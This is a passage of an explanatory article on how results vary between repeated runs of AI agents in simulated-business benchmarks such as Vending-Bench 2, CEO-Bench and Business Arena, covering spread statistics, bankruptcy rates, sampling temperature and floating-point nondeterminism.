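# Run-to-run variance and tail outcomes in long-horizon agent evaluations

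## What is a simulated-business evaluation, and why is one agent run several times?

In a simulated-business evaluation, an AI system runs a fictional company inside a computer program. The system buys stock, sets prices and pays bills for a simulated period, often a year, and its main score is usually the money the company has at the end. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) began this line of tests with a single vending machine. In later simulations, the AI runs a software startup for 500 days (*CEO-Bench*; Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) or up to four online stores for a year (*E-Commerce Bench*; Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

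Most single decisions in such a business are easy, such as ordering more cola when it runs low. The hard part is making thousands of them in a row without losing track of what has arrived, what it cost and what is still owed. Backlund and Petersson designed their simulation to measure how well a model does this. They also found that the same model, running the same vending machine, could do very well in one run and fail badly in another. Researchers therefore run each model several times and usually publish an average.

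### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To run a business, it needs software that shows it the current situation, carries out the actions it specifies and returns the results. This software is called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), and the model and harness together make up the agent. In the simplest agent, the model works in a loop, reading what has happened so far, calling a tool and reading the result before calling another.

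The same model can run a business quite differently under harnesses with different memory rules. In the original Vending-Bench, the harness passed the model only the most recent part of the history, 30,000 tokens in most experiments (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the model had to save anything older that it would need later in a notepad or database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that a test of "an agent" is a test of the harness and the model working together.

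The same guide distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, which sets up the test, records what happens and calculates the score. In a business simulation, the evaluation harness also has to simulate customers, suppliers, weather and a calendar.

### The rules of Vending-Bench 2

The best-known current example is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to Backlund and Petersson's simulation. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated and real businesses. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and it has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay that fee for more than ten consecutive days.

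To earn anything, the agent has to search the internet for wholesalers and email them to place orders. Deliveries go to a storage facility, and the agent uses other tools to move goods from there into the machine. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. The second version also makes the business harder to run than the first did. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after a deal, deliveries come late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. But the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders.

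An agent has to risk some of its $500 opening balance to survive, because the fee adds up to $730 over a year. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and its run would end about eleven days later.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The agent's instructions state that nothing else counts, including unrealized profits, so stock left unsold on the last day is worth nothing. The original Vending-Bench scored net worth, which also included cash still inside the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. The score has no fixed ceiling. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks. One run can therefore end near zero and another many thousands of dollars higher.

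### Runs, horizons and seeds

A run is one pass through the simulation, from the first day to the last or until it ends early. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and Fan and colleagues call it an "episode". Each run starts with the same $500 and no memory of earlier runs.

The length of a run is its horizon, which researchers count either in simulated days or in steps the agent takes. Simulations that cover the same number of days can differ widely in steps. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages to simulate a year. YC-Bench simulates a year at a startup in only about 500 steps, according to Fan and colleagues, who compared several business simulations. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 therefore has many more chances to make a mistake, or to fix one.

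Ruin is an outcome from which a run cannot recover. In these simulations that means bankruptcy, though the trigger varies. Vending-Bench 2 allows ten days of unpaid fees, while the startup in CEO-Bench goes bankrupt as soon as its cash drops below zero. A run that loses half its money in March but avoids bankruptcy can still earn it back by December.

A seed is a number that fixes a simulator's random draws. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same seed, so a researcher can reuse a seed to replay the same world. But if every part of a simulator drew from one shared sequence, a single extra action by the agent could shift every later draw, and the weather in June might depend on whether the agent ran an extra search in May. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving the parts of their simulator separate random number generators. With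 the same seed, an agent that pays for market research finds the same new customer groups in the same order, regardless of what it has done elsewhere in the company.

A seed fixes the simulated world, but the agent may still make different choices on a second run. Sometimes parts of the world also vary under the same seed. In Vending-Bench 2, a language model writes the suppliers' messages, and Fan and colleagues classify the simulation as not reproducible for that reason.

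### One run is one draw

Because the result changes from run to run, an agent has a distribution of possible final balances, some more likely than others, rather than a single score. Each run samples one balance from that distribution. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a coding agent and a model 52 times each on a single task, and wrote, "One run is a draw."

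Suppose that an agent goes through Vending-Bench 2 five times and finishes with these balances (the numbers are invented):

$0, $6,000, $8,000, $9,000, $12,000

The first run ended in bankruptcy. A researcher who ran the agent only once could have reported any of the five figures, and could not have known whether it was typical.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs, $35,000 / 5 = $7,000, though no run ended with that amount. The median is the middle value when the runs are sorted, here $8,000. It is higher than the mean because the bankruptcy lowers the mean, whereas the median would be the same if the worst run had ended with $5,000 instead of nothing.

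The standard deviation describes the spread, meaning how far a single run typically lies from the mean. To compute it:

1. Subtract the mean from each balance. This gives −7,000, −1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000.
2. Square the differences and add them up, which gives 80 million.
3. Divide by four, one less than the number of runs, because the mean came from the same five figures. The result, 20 million, is the variance.
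4. Take the square root, about $4,470.

The standard error estimates how far the average of a set of runs typically falls from the agent's true average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For these five runs, that is $4,470 / √5, or about $2,000. Adding runs shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation, which is a property of the agent and its environment. Extra runs only measure the standard deviation more precisely.

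Standard deviation and standard error are easy to confuse. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard prints a ± figure beside each average. With five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so the same ± figure could describe a fairly steady agent if it is a standard deviation, or a rather erratic one if it is a standard error.

Taking the bankrupt run out of the invented set gives a sense of how much one bad result can do:

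| Statistic | All five runs | Without the bankrupt run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $7,000 | $8,750 |
| Median | $8,000 | $8,500 |
| Standard deviation | about $4,470 | $2,500 |
| Standard error | about $2,000 | $1,250 |

One run out of five accounts for almost half of the standard deviation. The standard deviation treats unusually good and bad results alike, so the $12,000 run also adds to it. Someone worried about losing the business cares only about the tail, the rare and extreme end of the distribution (there is a lucky tail too, but in discussions of risk the word usually means the bad end). In the invented set, the tail is a single bankruptcy, which is too little data to estimate the agent's real chance of going bankrupt. That chance could be well below or well above one in five.

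### Why a test with hundreds of short tasks is different

Most tests of AI agents differ from this. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, consists of 500 short programming tasks. In each, the agent has to fix a reported problem in real software. It passes or fails each task, and its score is the share it passes. Luck affects the individual results here too, but much of it cancels out when they are combined into one score.

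If an agent had a 50 percent chance of passing each task, its score on a single task would be 0 or 100 percent, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Over 500 independent tasks, lucky passes and unlucky failures offset each other, so the standard deviation of the overall score falls to 50 / √500, or about 2.2 points. Scores on real tests usually vary less than that, because an agent passes some tasks every time and fails others every time, and those tasks add no variance.

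Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running each of their agents on all 500 tasks ten times. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Although this total was fairly stable, success on more than a third of the tasks depended on the attempt. The agent could solve 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 percent in all five.

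*AgentLens* (2026), another evaluation of coding agents, shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Over five identical runs, 16 of its 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others, yet the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaging alone cannot explain this, because if those 16 scenarios were coin tosses and all 32 were equally weighted, a plain pass rate would have a standard deviation of about six points. The index also includes graded judgments of the agent's work, which probably reduce the effect of a scenario changing from pass to fail.

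*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the general rule. The variance of a test score has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the agent's luck on each question, and their sum is divided by the number of questions. If a researcher repeats the test with the same questions, only the part from luck remains, still divided by the number of questions. With 500 questions, that division makes the remaining variance much smaller.

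This helps less with only a handful of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration beat another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. The scoring code reported three decimal places, but nobody had repeated any of the runs, so nobody could tell whether the lead would hold up. Even 500 tasks do not remove the problem entirely. Across the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, while papers often report improvements of two or three points.

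A business simulation is like a test with one question. There are no other questions to average over, so all of the luck in the run goes into the score.

The 365 days of a simulated year don't count as 365 independent tests, because each day begins with whatever the previous one left behind. An agent that spends its cash on stock nobody wants has to start the next morning without that cash, whereas failing one programming task doesn't affect the next. Good and bad days therefore don't cancel out in the way that separate tasks do. Fan and colleagues score six other things besides final assets, including negotiation and fraud avoidance. These scores help to explain why a run went as it did, but they don't add independent runs.

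The remaining option is to run the whole simulated year again, which is slow. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench, which had a limit of 2,000 messages, took five to ten hours of real time and produced one final figure each, so samples tend to be small. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard averages five runs per model, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each of three newer models. Fan and colleagues used five runs, and Chen and colleagues used three.

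Whether three or five runs are enough depends first on how widely an agent's results vary from run to run, and some agents vary much more than others. We also need to know how many runs it takes to measure that spread and which statistic describes the results fairly. Anyone thinking about giving an agent a real business needs to know how bad a single run could be, because they will get one run rather than the average of five.

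## How far apart do runs of the same model end?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run of a simulated startup with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. When the same model ran a simulated vending machine, its results were much closer together. So the spread depends on the business as well as the model. It also depends on the measure, because a model's results can differ widely in dollars even when no run loses money.

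### The first results, in February 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models through the original Vending-Bench, five times each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, starting with $500 and reaching an average net worth of $2,217.93. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476. Six of the nine models had at least one run without a sale.

Only three of Sonnet's five runs ended with a higher net worth than they started with. The other two must have ended between $476, the lowest result, and $500, the starting amount. The five final net worths add up to about $11,090, which leaves about $10,125 for the three runs that gained, or $3,375 each on average. The published mean therefore combines two runs that made no money with three that did well. Even if those three had all ended with the same net worth, the standard deviation across the five runs would be about $1,580, or 71 percent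 of the mean, and any difference between them would make it larger.

The runner-up, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged only $906.86, but it made a gain in four of its five runs, compared with three of five for Sonnet. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a loss might have picked o3-mini despite Sonnet's higher average, although a difference of one run means little with only five runs each.

Backlund and Petersson also had one person do the job for five hours, with no more preparation than the models had. This person finished with $844.05, more than the worst run of every model. Backlund and Petersson point out that the person had only one run that could go wrong, while each model had five, but they still thought human results would probably vary much less. That may well be true, but measuring the variation would require runs by several people, or several runs by the same person.

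### Millions of dollars or bankruptcy

Runs of the same model end furthest apart in simulations where the agent must spend heavily before it earns anything. In CEO-Bench (Chen et al.), the agent runs a software company that starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. For 500 simulated days, it sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large clients. Its score is the cash left on the last day.

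Sixteen models were each run three times, always with the same seed. The table lists the number of bankruptcies, the highest final balance and the average number of days the company lasted.

| Model | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Best final balance | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12,630,078 | 461.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11,313,982 | 294.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2,399,209 | 378.0 |
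| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,346 | 500.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,126 | 500.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $70,620 | 414.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | $64,459 | 470.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | $59,625 | 286.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 | $54,327 | 376.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $43,598 | 500.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $38,166 | 419.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,260 | 401.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | none | 155.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | none | 136.3 |
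| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | none | 137.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | none | 36.0 |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs failed, both around day 190. If we count each failure as zero, the three runs average $3.8 million with a standard deviation of $6.5 million. That is about 1.7 times the mean, the highest ratio possible for three results that can't fall below zero.

Claude Fable 5 had the best single run of any model and also went bankrupt once. Judging from its average survival time, the bankruptcy came around day 385, more than three quarters of the way through the simulation. Claude Opus 4.8's one bankruptcy came much earlier, around day 134, although its best run more than doubled the opening cash. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point, but the only run it completed ended with $33,260.

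Three models never went bankrupt: Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. But even in their best runs, they lost 63, 92 and 96 percent of their opening cash, respectively. Someone choosing a model only by how often it avoided bankruptcy would still prefer these three to Fable 5.

The small number of runs limits what we can conclude from these counts about any one model. A model with a 50 percent chance of bankruptcy per run would avoid it in all three runs one time in eight, so zero bankruptcies in three runs is weak evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation for survival time, but they appear to divide by the number of runs instead of by one less, which makes the figure about 18 percent smaller with three runs. They give 54 days for Fable 5, while the formula from the previous section gives 66.

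A second simulation produced similar all-or-nothing results in a very different business, consumer lending. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a lender's finances for 132 simulated months. Each month the agent can close the books to get an accurate picture, try to raise money, or do nothing. The company starts with $15 million and goes through a recession. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. A company that survives gets a valuation based mainly on revenue and remaining cash.

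Han and colleagues nominally ran each of their 11 models five times, and only 16 percent of the runs survived. They publish averages and standard deviations instead of individual results, but for several models the individual results are easy to recover. Z.ai's GLM-5 has an average score of $29.2 million, a standard deviation of $65.2 million and a survival rate of 20 percent. One surviving run worth about $146 million and four runs worth zero would produce these numbers. Two finance professionals who tried the same simulation both survived, averaging $152.2 million. So GLM-5 did about as well as the experts in one run, and its company failed in the other four.

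The small model Qwen3.5-9B did best, surviving four runs out of five with an average score of $78.8 million and a standard deviation of $44.7 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from the one ruined run. The other four runs must have averaged $98.5 million, with a standard deviation of only about $9 million.

At the other extreme, GPT-5.4 and four other models scored zero in every run. Their standard deviation was therefore also zero, which made them the most consistent models in the experiment by that measure alone.

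Gemini 3.1 Pro's listed survival rate of 50 percent is impossible with five runs. Its average of $26.1 million and standard deviation of $36.8 million fit two runs, one worth about $52 million and one worth nothing, so this entry probably should not be compared with the others on equal terms.

Han and colleagues also let the company's random events vary between runs, while Chen and colleagues reused one seed. Part of GLM-5's spread could therefore come from some runs having luckier events than others. That explanation works less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose one good run shows that it was possible to survive the events it faced.

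The two finance professionals' scores give some idea of how much human results vary. Their standard deviation of $29.6 million corresponds to scores of roughly $131 million and $173 million. But because these were two different people, the gap combines differences in skill with luck, so it is weak evidence of how much one person's results would vary over several attempts.

### Dollars, percentages and losses

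People tend to use "variance" for three different quantities. The absolute spread is the standard deviation in dollars. The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which makes it easier to compare a vending machine with a software company. The frequency of ruin is the share of runs that go bankrupt. A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

The best data on how far apart runs end come from *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026). In it, 15 models each ran a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries. Each model had ten runs, and the simulated world was the same every time. The shop starts with $80,000 and trades for 30 simulated days, with a year's holidays and seasonal demand compressed into them. The score is final net worth, counting unsold stock at 85 percent of cost and subtracting debts.

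Just over half of the 150 runs lost money. A shop that ends with $70,000 has made a loss but is still in business. Pan and colleagues calculated that differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2 percent of the variation in all the scores, and differences between models accounted for the rest.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, $188,488, and the largest absolute spread, with a standard deviation of $66,641. MiniMax M2.5 had the lowest average, $20,856, with a standard deviation of $27,897. Relative to its average, MiniMax's spread was much larger, at 134 percent compared with 35 percent for Gemini. MiniMax lost money in every run, and Gemini lost money in one of ten runs.

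Two models with almost the same absolute spread can carry very different risks. The standard deviation was $34,141 for Claude Fable 5 and $36,729 for Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 never lost money, while Opus 4.8 lost money in six of ten runs. Fable 5's average was high enough, at $164,204, that a run could fall two standard deviations below it and still end above $80,000. Opus 4.8 averaged $93,946, so a shortfall of less than half a standard deviation was enough to cause a loss.

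The relative spread can also mislead, because it depends on what the mean includes. Net worth in Business Arena includes the $80,000 that every shop started with. Opus 4.8's standard deviation is 39 percent of its average net worth but more than two and a half times its average profit, which was only about $13,900. For a model that loses money on average, a spread relative to profit has no useful meaning.

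### Is the spread narrowing?

In Vending-Bench 2, the best models now seem to vary less between runs than the early models did, at least relative to what they earn. This comparison relies on the ± figures beside the five-run averages on the Andon Labs leaderboard, which does not label them as standard deviations or standard errors. They may be standard deviations, since the charts in the original Vending-Bench paper shaded one standard deviation either side of the mean.

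The table therefore gives both readings for the top ten models of September 2026. If the printed figure is a standard error, the standard deviation is √5 (about 2.24) times as large.

| Model | Average balance | Printed ± | Relative spread if ± is a standard deviation | Relative spread if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 19% | 42% |
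| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 14% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 18% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | 13% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | 10% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | 5% | 11% |

Even the wider reading is well below the 71 percent or more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. It also rules out a bankruptcy in any of the 50 runs behind these averages. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, the standard deviation would be at least 56 percent of the mean, a minimum reached when the other four runs end with the same balance. The highest figure in the table is 42 percent. A similar calculation implies that GPT-6 Astra's worst run still made more than $10,000.

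This differs from the original Vending-Bench, in which every model had runs that went off course, but the comparison is rough because the two versions have different rules and scoring. The table also covers only ten of the 63 models on the leaderboard, chosen for their high averages. A model that went bankrupt in one or two of its five runs would have been unlikely to average high enough to be included.

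Comparing successive models from one company partly avoids this problem. Each average covers five runs, so the comparison is the same however we read the ± figure. That figure fell from 18 percent of the mean for GPT-5.5 to 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, mostly because average earnings roughly doubled. In dollars, it only fell from $1,346 to $1,074. The Claude Opus models show no such trend, with 17 percent for Opus 4.6, 11 percent for Opus 4.7 and 19 percent for Opus 5.

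These differences could also be partly noise. If two models had the same true spread and their results followed a bell curve, the standard deviations from five runs of each would still differ by a factor of two or more about one time in five.

In late September 2026, Andon Labs reported averages for the newest models it has written about but no ± figures, so their spreads can't be compared. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Andon Labs also noted that Opus 5.5 made less than its predecessor, Opus 5. The difference is $1,947, and its significance depends on what the unlabelled figure of $2,094 beside Opus 5 means. If it is a standard error, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in Opus 5's average alone. If it is a standard deviation, the standard error is only about $940, and the evidence that Opus 5.5 is worse at this task is much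 stronger, although the uncertainty in Opus 5.5's own average would still have to be added.

Business Arena allows a similar comparison between older and newer models, with ten runs each and standard deviations that are clearly labelled.

| Model | Average net worth | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Runs that lost money (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 16% | 0 |
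| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 28% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | $31,759 | 34% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 39% | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | $27,568 | 52% | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | 38% | 2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | $31,145 | 65% | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | 57% | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 134% | 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | $35,218 | 82% | 9 |

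In all five pairs, the newer model has the larger absolute spread. Its relative spread is smaller in three pairs and larger in two. Losses became less common for Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax, and slightly more common for Claude Opus, though a change from four to six in ten runs could easily be chance. A shop owner would presumably prefer Kimi K3 to Kimi K2.6 despite its wider spread in dollars, because most of the extra spread lies above the starting capital.

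Profits varied more in dollars across runs of GPT-5.6 Sol than across runs of GPT-5.5, but about as much relative to each model's average. GPT-5.5 earned an average of about $37,500, with a standard deviation of 50 percent of that average. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $88,900, with a standard deviation of 53 percent. The wider spread in dollars therefore doesn't clearly show that the newer model is less predictable.

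There is some evidence that the spread between runs has narrowed, mainly in relative terms and mainly in Vending-Bench 2. But strong models still go bankrupt in some simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, both among the strongest models available in mid-2026, each had no bankruptcies in five leaderboard runs of Vending-Bench 2 and no losses in ten runs of Business Arena, but each bankrupted the startup in two of three runs of CEO-Bench.

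The spread between Claude Fable 5's runs also depends on the simulation. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), its Vending-Bench 2 runs all ended in roughly the same range, well below Opus 4.7, at every reasoning-effort setting. In Business Arena it kept its capital in all ten runs. In CEO-Bench its results ranged from bankruptcy to $12.6 million, the best result of any model. Qwen 3.7 Max, by contrast, survived every run of CEO-Bench but lost money in every run of Business Arena.

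Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because Vending-Bench lets an agent build up earnings fairly steadily, while their simulated startup requires large investments that pay back much later. A narrow spread in one simulated business is poor evidence of a narrow spread in another, and a model's vending-machine results would have been almost no help in predicting that it might bankrupt a software company.

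## Where do the differences between runs come from?

Chance can enter a run in four places. The model picks its words partly at random. The computers running the model make tiny rounding errors, which can differ from one request to the next. In some simulations, a second language model writes the messages from suppliers or customers, and its wording can vary too. The simulator also draws random numbers for things such as the weather or the number of shoppers on a given day.

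GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs of CEO-Bench ended far apart, even though they all used the same seed. The seed controls only the simulator's draws, so market luck can't explain the differences.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

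pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes them 69 and 31 percent, while raising it to 2 makes them 55 and 45 percent. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

People usually run agents at a temperature above zero. In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues left the temperature at each provider's default. Each sampled token becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so one different word changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

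Many of these draws change only the wording of an order and make no difference to the business, but some settle a policy for the whole year. The agent in E-Commerce Bench chooses a shipping speed whenever it sends out orders, and fast shipping doubles the freight bill but cuts returns by a quarter. In 72 of the 88 runs that sold anything, the agent used a single speed for at least 98 percent of shipments. Yet for nine of the 18 models, the share of fast shipments differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs of the same model. Fan and colleagues concluded that the choice of speed reflected sampling rather than a considered policy.

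### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Even without a random draw, the same prompt often produces different text in different runs because of the way computers add numbers.

A computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Just above 1, BF16 can only store numbers about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

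A model's scores come from very long sums, which the chips split into blocks. The split depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server is processing together. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. In 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded that changing load is "the primary reason nearly all LLM inference endpoints are nondeterministic", as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish, which many people had blamed, has a real effect but isn't the main cause, according to a forum summary of the work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

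A tiny change in the scores affects the output only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it wrote "have". In another run with the same question and preceding text, "know" was more likely, at 49.75 percent to 43.91 percent. Models that reason at length before answering encounter many such near-ties.

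Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the score on a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors, both figures fell to zero. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

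Developers can remove most of this variation if they accept slower models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, an open-source program that serves language models, in which the batch no longer affects the order of the sums. Over 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the new mode produced one but was about 34 percent slower on average. The new mode also accepts a seed for the token draws, so it can repeat a run exactly even at a higher temperature. Changing the type of chip can still change the output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem with stricter rules for the arithmetic.

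Repeating a run exactly is useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't make an agent more dependable. If the repeated run ends in bankruptcy, the agent will go bankrupt every time, and its owner won't learn how often it would do so after a small change in the instructions or the market.

### When do two runs part?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest test of temperature 0 on agents. They tested three models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each setup through SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the standard deviations of the overall score, in percentage points.

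| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 didn't shrink the spread in any of the six pairs, so it clearly doesn't remove run-to-run variance. The evidence that it makes the spread larger is weak, because a standard deviation from ten passes is typically off by about a quarter. Temperature 0 can also make the agent worse. DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4 percent at temperature 0.

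Removing all the deliberate randomness leaves the spread about as wide as before, probably because the spread depends mainly on whether two runs diverge early and much less on what made them diverge. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference between two attempts came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it moved from the ninth token to the 32nd. Rounding errors take slightly longer than random draws to separate two runs. But these attempts run to many thousands of tokens, and the first difference typically fell within the first 1 percent, so nearly the whole task remained.

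Bjarnason and colleagues show how this happened in one task, where the agent had to add a method to the code that divides long lists into pages in Django, a popular web framework. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." The first attempt searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

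The example shows that two attempts can diverge over a single phrase, but it doesn't prove that the phrase decided the result. After the 94th token, the attempts differed in many other ways, any of which could have mattered. To test the effect of the phrase, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from each version and compare the success rates.

Early differences are also often harmless. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) gave 739 questions, ten times each, to an agent that answers by searching product documentation, and compared every pair of answers to the same question. The two answers were equivalent in about three quarters of the 33,255 pairs. For the other 8,092 pairs, they looked for the first step at which the agent had acted differently. The agent first differed in how it searched in 43.9 percent of these pairs, including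 20.1 percent where the difference was in how many searches it launched at once in the first round. In only 18.0 percent, the agent found its material in the same way and then wrote a different answer.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to token sampling, though they accept that the serving hardware may contribute. Their result suggests that an agent's choices about what to look up are the ones to watch, because it can't use information on a page it never reads.

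### Splitting the variance in two

A researcher who runs an agent several times on each of several seeds can separate the luck of the simulated world from everything else. The formula is

total variance = variance of the seed means + average variance within a seed

The first term measures how much worlds differ in difficulty for this agent. The second measures how much the agent's results vary when the world's random draws stay the same. It includes variation from token draws, rounding errors and any messages written by another model.

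Suppose that an agent has three runs on each of two seeds, with these invented balances:

| Seed | Balances | Mean | Variance within the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 | $6,000 | 2.67 million |
| B | $8,000, $10,000, $12,000 | $10,000 | 2.67 million |

The two means are each $2,000 from the overall mean of $8,000, so their variance is 4 million. Adding the average variance within a seed gives 6.67 million, which is also the variance of all six balances. The match is exact only if each variance is calculated by dividing by the number of values rather than by one less. In this example, the choice of world accounts for 60 percent of the variance.

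A few runs per seed give only a rough estimate of each seed's mean. Random variation within seeds then inflates the first term, the variance between seed means, and makes the worlds look more different than they are. A researcher can correct for this by dividing the within-seed variance by the number of runs per seed and subtracting the result from the first term.

An evaluation that uses one seed throughout, as CEO-Bench does, can measure only the second term. Its spread does not include the variation that easier or harder markets would cause. An evaluation that runs the agent once on each of several seeds measures the sum of the two terms but cannot separate them.

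### A market in which little but the wording varies

E-Commerce Bench is close to a natural experiment on the second term. Its agent starts the year with 100,000 yuan. A formula determines how many units customers buy, based on price, season, promotions and the store's reputation. The formula needs a few random numbers, for instance to round fractional sales to whole units, and all the runs draw these from the same seed.

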